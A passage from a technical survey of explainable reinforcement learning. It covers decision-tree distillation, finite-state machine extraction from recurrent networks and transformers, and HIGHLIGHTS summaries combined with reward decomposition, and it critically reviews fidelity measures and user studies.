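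The tree's inputs can also differ from the network's. In Pong, the network receives pixels, while the tree receives numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, that other software extracts from the screen. This makes the tree far easier to read, but the tree cannot show how the network finds the ball.

### Scores and proofs

The trees scored as well as the networks in three of the four tasks below. In cart-pole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot. The toy version of Pong replaces the opponent with a wall.

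| Task | Network's score | Tree's score | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Toy Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Cart-pole | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree wins. Instead, they picked five random states and calculated how far the inputs could change at each one before the tree's action changed. This took under three seconds per state. Reluplex, a tool for verifying neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of these states on a comparable network, and ran out of time after an hour on the fifth.

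Linear inequalities can express both the rules of toy Pong and the tree, so a solver can search a whole range of starting positions for one from which the paddle misses the ball. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but the solver found such a position near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moves back and forth and may miss. Adding a node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. After either change, the solver proved that the tree never loses, provided that the ball has a minimum vertical speed.

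The original network did not fail from that position, so the fault was in the copied tree, although the researchers could not tell whether the network failed from other positions. Because a tree can behave differently from the network it copies, a proof about the tree can also miss faults in the network.

In cart-pole, the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten steps and relies on a linear approximation of the physics. The researchers also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the target position, but neither the network nor its tree was stable. They therefore built a second tree by copying a different controller, which they had computed from a model of the physics. They proved that this tree is stable close to the target, but the proof does not apply to the network.

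### Three meanings of fidelity

A small tree usually cannot match a network in every state, so its fidelity depends on which states are used to measure it. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (Bewley, 2020) sets out several possible measures, including agreement on the states the network visits, agreement on those the tree visits, and equal return.

A copy's fidelity on the states the network visits can differ widely from its fidelity on the states the copy itself visits, even for the delivery robot. Suppose the network always takes its more probable action, and the copy is the rule "stop if there is an obstacle, otherwise drive on". The copy errs only when the road is clear and the battery is low. If the network is in that state 2% of the time, the copy's fidelity is 98%. But the copy never stops to recharge there, so it may be in that state 30% of the time, and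 its fidelity on its own states is then 70%. The 98% measures how well the rule describes the robot as it works now. If the rule were in control, the robot would depart from the network's choice 30% of the time.

Return is a third measure of how well the tree copies the network, but two policies can have the same return and behave differently. With a low battery, driving on is worth less than stopping because the battery dies half the time. If the battery lasted through 73% of such trips, both actions would be worth 5.9, and the copy would have the same expected return as the network even though it never stops to recharge.

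Bewley describes an experiment with car-driving policies in which the largest trees had over 99.9% accuracy on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

On this account, the right measure depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to replace the network with a tree should judge the tree by its return and can then discard the network, while someone who wants to understand the network should judge the tree by its fidelity. For this second purpose, a copy that outperforms the network is a bad result because it hides the network's weaknesses. The argument extends Zhou's 2004 critique of the 1995 criteria for extracted rules.

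Bewley criticises the VIPER paper for training a tree largely on the states that copies of the network visit, and then using the tree to prove properties of the network. The second criticism seems unfair, since Bastani and colleagues present the tree itself as the policy to verify and report a fault in it that the network did not have. But the criticism does apply to anyone who cites a proof about a tree as evidence about the network it was copied from.

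Bewley also argues that nobody should use return to evaluate a copy trained for fidelity, but this goes slightly too far. Equal return is weak evidence of fidelity, but an exact copy would get the same average return as the network, so a large difference in return shows that the copy differs from the network somewhere important.

### When agreement and score diverge

A decision tree can perform worse than the network it was copied from. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used VIPER to copy networks trained with PPO into trees. The trees matched the networks in cart-pole. In DoorKey, where an agent needs a key to get through a door, the networks scored 0.97 on average and the trees 0.55. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft gently between two flags, the networks averaged 283 and the trees 164.

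These results come from three training runs per task, and the trees' scores varied a lot. The researchers also limited the trees to a depth of six, which allows at most 64 leaves, whereas the Pong tree of Bastani and colleagues had 385. Deeper trees might have closed some of the gap. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, the trees outscored the networks by 329 to 174. Such trees are useful as controllers, but the difference in scores suggests that they don't behave like the networks they are meant to explain.

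Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by training an if-else program directly instead of copying a network. Their programs scored 0.95 in DoorKey and 260 in LunarLander. The researchers have not yet tested whether people find the programs easier to understand.

Other researchers have tried to use Shapley values to help choose which states a copy learns from. Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER for tasks with two actions, and Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, extended it to Atari games. Their version reduces each screen to 16 numbers, computes their Shapley values, and groups states with similar values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it picks the state whose Shapley values are closest to equidistant from the two cluster centres and queries the network for its action there.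 It then fits a readable model to these borderline states.

This leaves very little training data. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, so there are only 36 training states. *ReShap* drops the selection step and fits its models to every state the network visited in 1,000 episodes. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe the features.

Both papers compare trees with simpler models such as logistic regression, which gives each action a weighted sum of the features and picks the action with the highest total. In both, agreement with the network and performance in the game can point in opposite directions:

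| Source | Copy | States where it agrees with the network | Score relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and Zhao | Logistic regression, Ms. Pac-Man (PPO) | 82.9% | Lower |
| Qian and Zhao | Tree, Road Runner (DQN) | 54.7% | Slightly higher |
| *ReShap* | Tree, LunarLander (DQN) | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| *ReShap* | Logistic regression, LunarLander (DQN) | 73.0% | 198.4% |

This has several possible explanations. Some disagreements may matter little, since Road Runner has 18 actions and a few of them may have much the same effect, while others may be serious, like the missed turning in the corridor. Also, unlike VIPER, *ReShap* never runs its copies to collect more data, so a copy that drifts into unfamiliar states has not been trained on them.

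*ReShap* concludes that return should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That is reasonable for choosing a replacement policy, but a copy that earns nearly twice the network's return cannot be used to explain why the network lands so badly.

A tree can also agree closely with a network while explaining almost nothing about it. In both Atari games that *ReShap* studied, the network trained with A2C took the same action in every recorded state, so a tree with a single leaf reproduces those actions perfectly.

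### Trees with thousands of nodes

A three-node tree is easy to read, but trees copied from more complicated policies can have thousands of tests. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policies of simulated drones that exchange messages while they search a grid for targets. With a maximum depth of 15, the tree for each drone had about 1,800 tests and agreed with the network in 97.9% of held-out states. Raising the maximum depth to 20 increased the number of tests to about 4,200 and the agreement to 98.3%.

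No one can take in a tree of that size as a whole, but people can still use it to explain single decisions, because reaching any action takes at most 15 or 20 tests. A path can often be described with fewer conditions than it has tests. In a LunarLander tree from *ReShap*, one path tests whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.05, then whether the rate of rotation is at most 0.02, then whether the vertical velocity is at most −0.1. The last test makes the first redundant, so two conditions describe the path.

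The features a tree tests matter as much as its number of nodes. The LunarLander tree tests physical quantities. The Atari trees in the same paper test numbers that a network computes from the screen, such as "feature 13". Nobody knows what these numbers stand for, so a short path through such a tree is easy to follow but explains very little. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. When they used only the raw observations, agreement fell to 78.2%.

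Pruning shrinks a tree by replacing its lower branches with the most common action among the states that reach them. Pruning the battery test from the robot's tree leaves the rule "stop if there is an obstacle, otherwise drive on", which has 98% fidelity on the network's states but never stops to recharge. Ordinary pruning removes distinctions that rarely matter in the data, but some of these may be crucial in use.

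The drone trees also lost fidelity when they were smaller, with agreement falling from 95.4% at depth 12 to 91.2% at depth 10. Farooq and Iqbal suggest keeping the full tree for verification and extracting pieces of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions for a person to check. This seems better than pruning the whole tree, because the person sees part of the tree that the researchers tested. *ReShap*, by contrast, prints trees pruned to a depth of three but reports the fidelity and return of the full trees, so those scores do not apply to the trees that readers see.

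High fidelity does not guarantee that a property of a large tree also holds for the network. Farooq and Iqbal state a worst-case bound:

P(failure with the network) ≤ P(failure with the tree) + H × ε

where H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the share of states in which the tree and the network disagree. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the last term is 4.2. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound gives no information. Put another way, a tree with 97.9% fidelity can be expected to differ from the network about four times in a full episode, and one difference may be enough to cause a collision.

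They therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with those for the trees. The estimated chance of a collision was 0.3% with the trees and 0.2% with the networks. The chance of capturing every target was 43.8% with the trees and 48.2% with the networks. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when drones were close to colliding, which helps explain why the collision figures were similar. The simulations are evidence that the safety result also holds for the networks, but they don't prove it, and they cover only the starting positions tested.

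### Testing whether people can follow a tree

Qian and Zhao ran a study with 30 people who had training in reinforcement learning. They showed the participants four states from Ms. Pac-Man, described by their feature values, along with a tree copied from a PPO network. The participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

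The comprehension task tests whether people can trace a path, which is necessary for using a tree but does not show that they understand the network. A participant could answer every question correctly and still be wrong about the network wherever the tree misrepresents it. The task also used only one tree, so it cannot show whether trees are easier to use than another kind of explanation. In a better test, participants would study the tree for a while, then predict the network's actions in new states without seeing the tree.

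*ReShap* reports a similar study with 50 people. Its four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, the features at the top of Qian and Zhao's tree. The path that *ReShap* traces through its own tree uses features 13, 7 and 11. The participants therefore appear to have worked with the older tree, in which case their answers provide little evidence about the newer method.

### Turning a path into text

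A language model can turn a path through a tree into sentences. *ReShap* prompts the model with the name of the game, the feature values and the tree, and instructs it to check each test in turn, report the action at the end of the path, and explain the choice in terms of the game. In the published Ms. Pac-Man example, the model correctly follows three tests to action 7. It then explains that the agent took this action because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs.

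The generated text adds little to the path, because the features have no known meaning. The network had chosen action 7 in about 99.7% of the 76,141 training states that reached this leaf, and the text mistakenly cites this as evidence that the agent was very certain. The percentage measures how consistently the network chose the action across those states, not how strongly it preferred the action in any one of them. A network that gave action 7 a probability of 0.51 every time, and always took its most probable action, would produce a figure of 100%.

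An ordinary program could trace the path without risk of error and fill in a fixed sentence. A language model is more useful when the features have names and the reader wants a short summary of a long path. Even then, the word "because" describes how the tree reached its decision. As with the robot's two equivalent trees, the stated reason can depend on which test comes first, and the reader couldn't tell this from the sentence.

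## Turning a recurrent network into a finite-state machine

A decision tree maps the current input to an action, so it can copy a network faithfully only if the network has no memory. A recurrent network has one, a list of numbers called the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, describe such a policy with two equations:

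aₜ = π(hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = δ(fₜ, hₜ)

The network picks its action from its current hidden state. It then combines that state with features of the current observation to get the next hidden state. The same observation can therefore lead to different actions at different times. Koul and colleagues turn the network into a Moore machine, which has a finite number of memory states. Each state has one action, and a table gives the next state for each combination of state and observation.

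Suppose the delivery robot sees a signal light at every step and has to stop exactly two steps after each red light. Its current input doesn't show whether to stop now, but this Moore machine keeps track of what it needs:

| Memory state | Action | Next state after green | Next state after red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | Drive on | GG | GR |
| GR | Drive on | RG | RR |
| RG | Stop | GG | GR |
| RR | Stop | RG | RR |

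The letters are the last two signals, older one first. GG and GR have the same action but must be separate states because, at the next step, the robot drives on after GG and stops after GR.

A trained network might store the last three signals as three numbers, near 1 for red and near −1 for green. Rounding a hidden state such as (−0.94, 0.88, −0.97) to (−1, 1, −1) gives one of eight codes. The signal from three steps ago no longer affects any action, so the eight codes form four pairs, and the two codes in each pair behave identically. Merging each pair into one state produces the table above.

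### Rounding the hidden state

Real hidden states are rarely so tidy, so Koul and colleagues train extra networks to do the rounding:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states and observation features.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the hidden states and one on the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from it. Here every unit of the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
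3. Insert the autoencoders into the network as "bottlenecks", so that the hidden state and the features pass through these codes at every step.
4. If performance drops, fine-tune the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
5. Run the new network and record each transition: the memory code, the observation code, the next memory code and the action. The distinct codes become the states and observations of a Moore machine.
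6. Minimise the machine by merging states and observations that it does not need to keep apart.

Rounding has no useful gradient, so training treats it as if it left each number unchanged. The units must also be able to settle at 0, which is difficult with the usual tanh function because it is steep there. They therefore use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), which is flat around 0.

The first tests of the method used tasks where the correct machine was known. In Mode Counter, the agent has to identify which of four modes the environment is in. One version requires only the current observation, another requires only counting steps, and a third requires both. The method recovered the exact minimal machine, with 4 or 10 states, in 11 of 12 trials. In the remaining trial, the network with bottlenecks was 98% accurate and the machine had 50 states instead of 10.

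Small copying errors also added states to a machine in a test on strings of 0s and 1s. One network had learned to accept strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A 16-unit bottleneck produced 316 states, which minimisation reduced to the correct 4. With an 8-unit bottleneck, accuracy was 96% and 115 states remained after minimisation.

For six Atari games, they tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes:

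| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before minimising | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

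A code of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, yet the Pong network used fewer than 400. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from rare moments that the autoencoders reconstructed badly. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks, but the network with bottlenecks fails to press it and runs out of time.

Koul and colleagues concluded from the minimal machines that the Pong network does not need its memory, because the current observation alone determines the next state. The Bowling and Freeway networks do not use the screen (the Freeway network always moves up), and the other three use both memory and observations.

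### What minimisation can distort

Two of these researchers later helped revise that view. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found the minimal machines hard to interpret because they merge situations that look unrelated to a person. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single state covered a screen from early in the game, another with a ghost very close, and a third from near the end.

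For example, suppose the robot's lights always repeat green, green, red. The robot then visits only GG, GR and RG, and it always sees red in GG and green in the other two. The record leaves all other transitions blank. Koul and colleagues use a minimisation method published in 1959 for machines with unspecified transitions, which can fill in the blanks in whatever way gives the fewest states. It can merge GG and GR, since both have the action "drive on" and they never respond differently to the same light in the record.

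The resulting two-state machine reproduces every recorded action, but in its table, a driving robot stops after a green light. If every light were green, this machine would stop at every other step, whereas the real robot would never stop.

The Atari records probably contain many such blanks. The researchers used deterministic versions of the games, and one Pong machine had 380 states and 374 observations before minimisation, almost one observation per state. A table mapping observations to actions could reproduce such a record even if the network relied on its memory. This weakens the conclusion that the Pong network needs no memory.

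Lunar Lander, which does involve randomness, provides some evidence of the problem. Minimisation should preserve a machine's behaviour, but in one of the trials by Danesh and colleagues it reduced the score from 204.9 to 147, probably because new runs reached transitions that were missing from the record.

### Which memory states matter

Danesh and colleagues start from the full machine and simplify only how they draw it. They replace each unbranched chain of states with one arrow, unroll loops that the agent goes through only once, and combine parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, the states where the observation affects which state comes next. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points. Their Boxing machines had none, although the earlier paper concluded that the Boxing network used both memory and observations.

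A Pong machine had one decision point, where it entered one of three loops at the start of each round. To see what the choice depended on, the researchers took two screens that led to different loops and applied integrated gradients, with one screen as the baseline for the other. The two screens were almost identical, but the ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds. The resulting map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles, which could be mistaken for evidence of tactics.

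They then tested whether such choices affect the score. Their "functional pruning" removes the least-used branch at a decision point, redirects the machine to the most-used branch, and keeps the change if the score does not fall. In all seven Atari games they studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score, including all 102 in one Space Invaders machine. A fixed sequence of actions would therefore have scored as well as these machines. They got the same result for networks trained with another algorithm, R2D2. The Pong result fits the earlier guess by Greydanus and colleagues that such a network wins with a precise series of moves.

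The states that mix unrelated screens are artefacts of extraction, because minimisation creates them. The unnecessary branches are artefacts of training, since the network does respond to the ball's starting position even though it gains nothing by doing so. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

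Pruning shows what a policy needs in one environment, which may be less than what the network can do. Because the lights follow a fixed cycle, the robot could repeat "drive, drive, stop" without looking at them. It would still respond correctly if someone changed the cycle, but neither the recorded runs nor the pruned machine would show this.

Observations mattered more in three control tasks that involve randomness. In cart-pole, the pruned machine had four states and two decision points and still earned the perfect score of 500. It pushes the cart left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes it right. In Lunar Lander, 184 of one machine's 195 decision points remained after pruning. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes produced mostly different states, and the researchers could not get a readable machine. They suggest that the rounding may be inadequate,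 or that the networks store many separate sequences and follow whichever best matches the screen.

### Extraction by queries

Some methods build a machine by querying the network, without inserting anything into it. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) applies the L* algorithm to networks that accept or reject strings. L* runs particular strings through the network, builds a machine from the resulting classifications, and corrects the machine when given a counterexample, a string that the machine and the network classify differently.

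Finding counterexamples is the hard part, and Weiss and colleagues use the hidden state to do it. They divide the hidden states into groups to make a second, rough machine, and compare it with the proposed one. When the two machines give different results, the researchers query the network to find out which is wrong. They then correct the proposed machine or, if the rough one is wrong, split a group.

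They compared this with random testing on two networks trained to recognise balanced parentheses, allowing 400 seconds for each extraction:

| Network | Search for counterexamples | Agreement with the network | Deepest nesting handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| GRU | Random strings | 87.12% | 2 |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 99.98% | 8 |
| LSTM | Random strings | 94.19% | 3 |

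The hidden-state search revealed errors in the networks. One network had correctly classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings as valid or invalid email addresses, but it accepted the invalid address "25.net".

Random strings are a weak test of an extracted machine. In *Learning Finite State Models from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Muškardin, Aichernig and colleagues use only the network's inputs and outputs, but they use the machine learned so far to choose their tests. They found faulty generalisations that other extraction techniques had missed. A similar method, which Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig describe in *Testing-based Black-box Extraction of Simple Models from RNNs and Transformers*, won a competition for extracting simple models from RNNs and transformers. Access to the hidden state can speed up the search for counterexamples, but careful testing may work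 as well without it.

Access to hidden states has a clearer advantage for finding out what the network stores. Enough queries could recover the robot's four-state table, but they could never show that the network also keeps the signal from three steps ago. The eight-state machine shows this, but minimising the machine removes that information. If the record includes every transition, the minimal machine depends only on the network's inputs and outputs, even though a model-specific method produced it.

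Extraction without queries or access to the network's internals also works for policies. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train recurrent policies for tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, then fit small controllers to records of observations and actions. They criticise the bottleneck method because the number of possible memory codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the method cannot represent random changes of memory, and training through its rounding step gives biased gradients. They instead train a surrogate network with a chosen number of memory states.

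With three memory states, these controllers came close to the networks' scores on most of seven tasks, the largest of which has about 520,000 states. On the task "evade", the controller scored 0.84 and the network 0.85. The researchers could calculate the controllers' scores exactly but had to estimate the networks' scores from simulations. A similar score does not show that the network itself has only three memory states. A three-state controller may also be hard to read, because it needs an entry for every combination of memory state and observation. "Evade" has about 158,000 observations, so its controller could need nearly half a million entries.

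### Transformers and language-model agents

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have no hidden state that they update from one input to the next. In *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) point out that a transformer processes a whole sequence at once, so any step-by-step transition is a simulation of what it does. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) treat the activity just before the output layer as the state and adapt the method of Weiss and colleagues. They used single-layer transformers that learned small artificial languages.

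The extraction recovered the target machine in 19 of 21 runs, but this figure is partly misleading because an extracted machine can describe the rule a network should have learned rather than the one it follows. On the language of strings with an odd number of 1s, the extraction produced the correct machine in two of three runs. Near the end of long strings, however, the transformers were right only about 46% of the time, and the extracted machines matched them only about half the time.

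Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) go furthest in checking this in *Differentiable Exact Learning*. They trained small recurrent controllers, which move around a grid reading and writing symbols, to imitate demonstrations of arithmetic and of a program that can simulate any Turing machine. One controller for the simulation task had only 4,335 parameters. They extracted machines from the controllers by grouping nearby hidden states or, in a variant whose memory consists of probabilities, by taking the most probable transitions. They then proved that eight extracted machines carry out the intended algorithms on inputs of any length.

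Those proofs apply to the networks only under further assumptions. For machines made by grouping hidden states, the proofs assume that no later run of the network would change the extracted graph. In one example, the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but does not prove it. Papazov and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can calculate how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that two such machines always agree.

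None of this recent work extracts a machine from the internal activity of a large language model. For language-model agents, *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds machines from logs instead. The machine for an airline customer-service agent had 6 states when each state stood for a broad type of message or tool use, and 18 when each tool had its own state. Each state records only the latest activity, so the machine cannot represent a choice that depends on something earlier, as with the robot's two-step delay. The method also deletes any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of a state, so the machine could omit a rare but serious mistake.

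## Video summaries and divided rewards

A run of a trained agent can last thousands of steps, and at most of them little depends on what the agent does. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines two older techniques to show a few decisive moments and the kinds of reward the network predicted at each one. HIGHLIGHTS chooses the moments, and reward decomposition divides the Q-values by kind of reward.

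### Choosing the moments

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, score each state s by the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

This is the same gap that VIPER uses to favour states where a wrong action could be costly.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward now has two parts, one for deliveries and one for the battery, so its Q-values differ from the earlier ones. On a clear road with a low battery, stopping is worth 5 and driving on is worth 1, for a score of 4. With a full battery, driving on is worth 4 and stopping is worth 3, for a score of 1. A summary with room for only one of these states would show the robot stopping to recharge.

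HIGHLIGHTS builds its summary while the agent plays:

1. Compute the score of the current state.
2. If the summary still has room, or the score beats the lowest one in it, add a clip of the steps around this state. If the summary was full, drop the lowest-scoring clip.
3. After adding a clip, wait a set number of steps before considering another, so that clips don't overlap.
4. Continue for a fixed number of games.

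For Pac-Man, Amir and Amir used five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 games. The highest-scoring states may be very similar, such as five narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it if the new state scores higher, so less important states of other kinds can stay in. In tests, people picked the stronger of two agents more often from either version's summaries than from random clips. HIGHLIGHTS has since become a baseline for newer methods, such as the written summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

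Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score makes less sense when there are many actions, because an agent may never consider the worst one. If the robot could also reverse into traffic, and this was worth −20 in both states, the scores would be 25 and 24 and would hardly distinguish the states. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) instead describes critical states as those where one action is worth much more than the others. The gap between the best and second-best actions measures this, and it is still 4 and 1 for the robot. *Why?* (2021) compares the best action with a random one, which gives 9.7 and 8.3.

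Septon and colleagues use the second-best gap for Ms. Pac-Man, where the controls allow nine actions but the game turns each diagonal move into a straight one. Their networks always gave these redundant actions low Q-values. Some of those values must be wrong, since a diagonal move with the same effect as the best move is worth just as much. The original score would have been distorted by these errors. But accurate estimates would be a problem for the second-best gap, which would then be zero wherever the best move had a duplicate.

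A high score doesn't guarantee an informative clip either. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that in a small version of Pac-Man, high-scoring states tend to be those where Pac-Man is right next to food and a player wouldn't need guidance. The scores also come from the network's own estimates. Amir and Amir note that a poorly trained agent may not give high scores to the states that people consider important. If a robot had never learned that a low battery matters, its summary might leave out low-battery states, even though a developer would want to see that fault.

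### One Q-value for each kind of reward

The clips show what an agent did at important moments but not what it stood to gain. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, divide the reward into meaningful types and train a network to output a separate Q-value for each type. The agent adds these up for each action and takes the action with the highest total. For the robot on a clear road with a low battery, the values are:

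| | Delivery | Battery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping | −1 | 6 | 5 |
| Driving on | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| Stopping minus driving on | −5 | 9 | 4 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the last row a reward difference explanation. The robot stops because the gain for the battery outweighs the loss on deliveries. With many reward types, such a list becomes hard to take in, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation. This starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the robot, the battery advantage of 9 is enough, because the delivery disadvantage is only 5. If the reward also had a part for quiet running and stopping gained 1 there, the explanation would leave it out. A second set contains just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the first set is needed. For the robot, it contains only the delivery disadvantage.

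The parts are useful as predictions only if the network learns them correctly. An earlier training method, HRA, learns each reward type's Q-values as if that type alone controlled the agent. If an action leads the robot to the clear road with a low battery, and future rewards are not discounted, HRA credits that action with the best future value of each type separately, 4 for deliveries and 6 for the battery. The robot cannot achieve the total of 10, because it would have to drive on to get the 4 and stop to get the 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a method called drQ, which finds the next action with the best total and uses that action's value for every type. This gives −1 for deliveries and 6 for the battery, a total of 5. They prove that drQ converges to the correct parts if it stores its values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state, but the proof does not extend to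 deep networks.

In a small grid world, an agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and pushed against a wall until the episode ended. The divided Q-values showed why. HRA predicted reward from both the treasure and gold elsewhere, even though taking the treasure would end the episode. In Lunar Lander, HRA gave large positive values to penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. They would probably have missed it if they had seen only the total Q-values. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports a similar discovery in a strategy game, where reward bars showed that an agent's predictions exaggerated the penalties it would receive for attacking its own side.

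The agents trained with drQ landed safely. Surprisingly, in their explanations, the differences between actions near the landing pad came almost entirely from shaping rewards, which designers add to guide training, and hardly at all from the penalty for crashing. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the shaping rewards dominate the agent's decisions. The result does not show that the crash penalty is unimportant to the policy, because the penalty cancels out of the difference if the agent would land safely after either action.

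Someone also has to choose the reward types. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to do this by reading the reward function's code and rewriting it to return each part separately.

Once the parts are separate, their weights can be changed and the action values recalculated. Doubling the delivery values makes stopping worth 4 and driving on worth 5, which suggests that the robot would drive on. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), which divides the values of footballers' actions in this way, warns that such a calculation only tests how sensitive the existing estimates are. A robot retrained with the new weights would also act differently later on, which would change the values themselves.

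### Two user studies of the combined system

Septon and colleagues trained four agents for a simulated motorway and three for Ms. Pac-Man, each with different priorities. For example, the motorway agent "Fast and Furious" earned a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for moving to the right-most lane. Participants looked at a summary of each agent, then compared the reward types in pairs and judged which one the agent prioritised, or whether it was indifferent.

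The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. Two groups saw states that HIGHLIGHTS had chosen, and two saw states sampled at random from the agent's runs. Within each pair, one group watched short video clips and the other saw still images with bars showing the divided Q-values. The summaries had eight clips or images for the motorway and five for Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recruited 164 people for each study, excluded those who were inattentive or hurried, and analysed the answers of the remaining 127 for the motorway and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

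In both studies, the two groups shown reward bars gave significantly better answers than the two groups shown clips, with p-values from 0.014 to 0.018 in the motorway study and below 0.001 in the Ms. Pac-Man study. HIGHLIGHTS clips led to significantly better answers than random clips only in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002). Among people shown reward bars, the choice of states made no significant difference overall in either study.

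Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination helps when an agent's priorities are close together. They point to two agents, for which these were the average success rates:

| What participants saw | Fast and Furious | Ms. Pac-Man agent that preferred blue ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26% | 30% |
| Random states with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS states with bars | 55% | 31% |

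This evidence is weak because the researchers picked these two agents from seven, and the confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap for Fast and Furious. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about a third of the time, and no group did better than that on the agent that preferred blue ghosts.

The main result is better supported, but the task favoured the bars. Participants had to work out which rewards an agent prioritised, and the bars display expected rewards directly. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the technique may have suited the task too well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, the same kind of information the bars display. The study therefore shows that people can read the bars, but provides less evidence about whether they could use them to predict an agent's next move or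 find a fault. People with bars also saw still images instead of clips, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bars.

Septon and colleagues argue that divided rewards, unlike saliency maps, reflect the agent's true decision-making. Their bars do show the numbers that the agent adds up to choose an action. But because the agents learned with HRA, these numbers may be badly wrong as forecasts of what the agent will collect. In Ms. Pac-Man, participants also saw bars only for the chosen action. If the robot's explanation gave only −1 for deliveries and 6 for the battery, it would not show that driving on offered 4 for deliveries.

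### Why the pair fits neither family

HIGHLIGHTS is model-agnostic if Q-values count as outputs, because it needs those values and a way to run the agent, but not the weights. Reward decomposition requires control of training, the highest level of access, because an ordinary network outputs only the total. The parts can't be recovered from that total, since 5 could be −1 plus 6 or 2 plus 3.

Once the network is trained, however, reading the explanation requires only its outputs. Part of the output is interpretable by design, but the layers that compute it remain opaque. If the estimates are accurate, the value for each part of the reward depends only on the policy, the environment and how the reward was divided, so two networks with different architectures and the same policy would produce the same bars.

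This creates a problem for anyone who wants to explain a network that is already in use. Retraining it with divided rewards produces a new network, which may act for different reasons. The alternative is to leave the policy unchanged and train a second network to estimate each part of the policy's expected reward, but these estimates would play no role in choosing its actions. Actor-critic agents have a similar separation, since one component chooses the actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the technique to these agents by dividing the critic's estimates into parts. Those estimates guide the policy during training but need not be computed when it acts.

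### Dividing rewards by time

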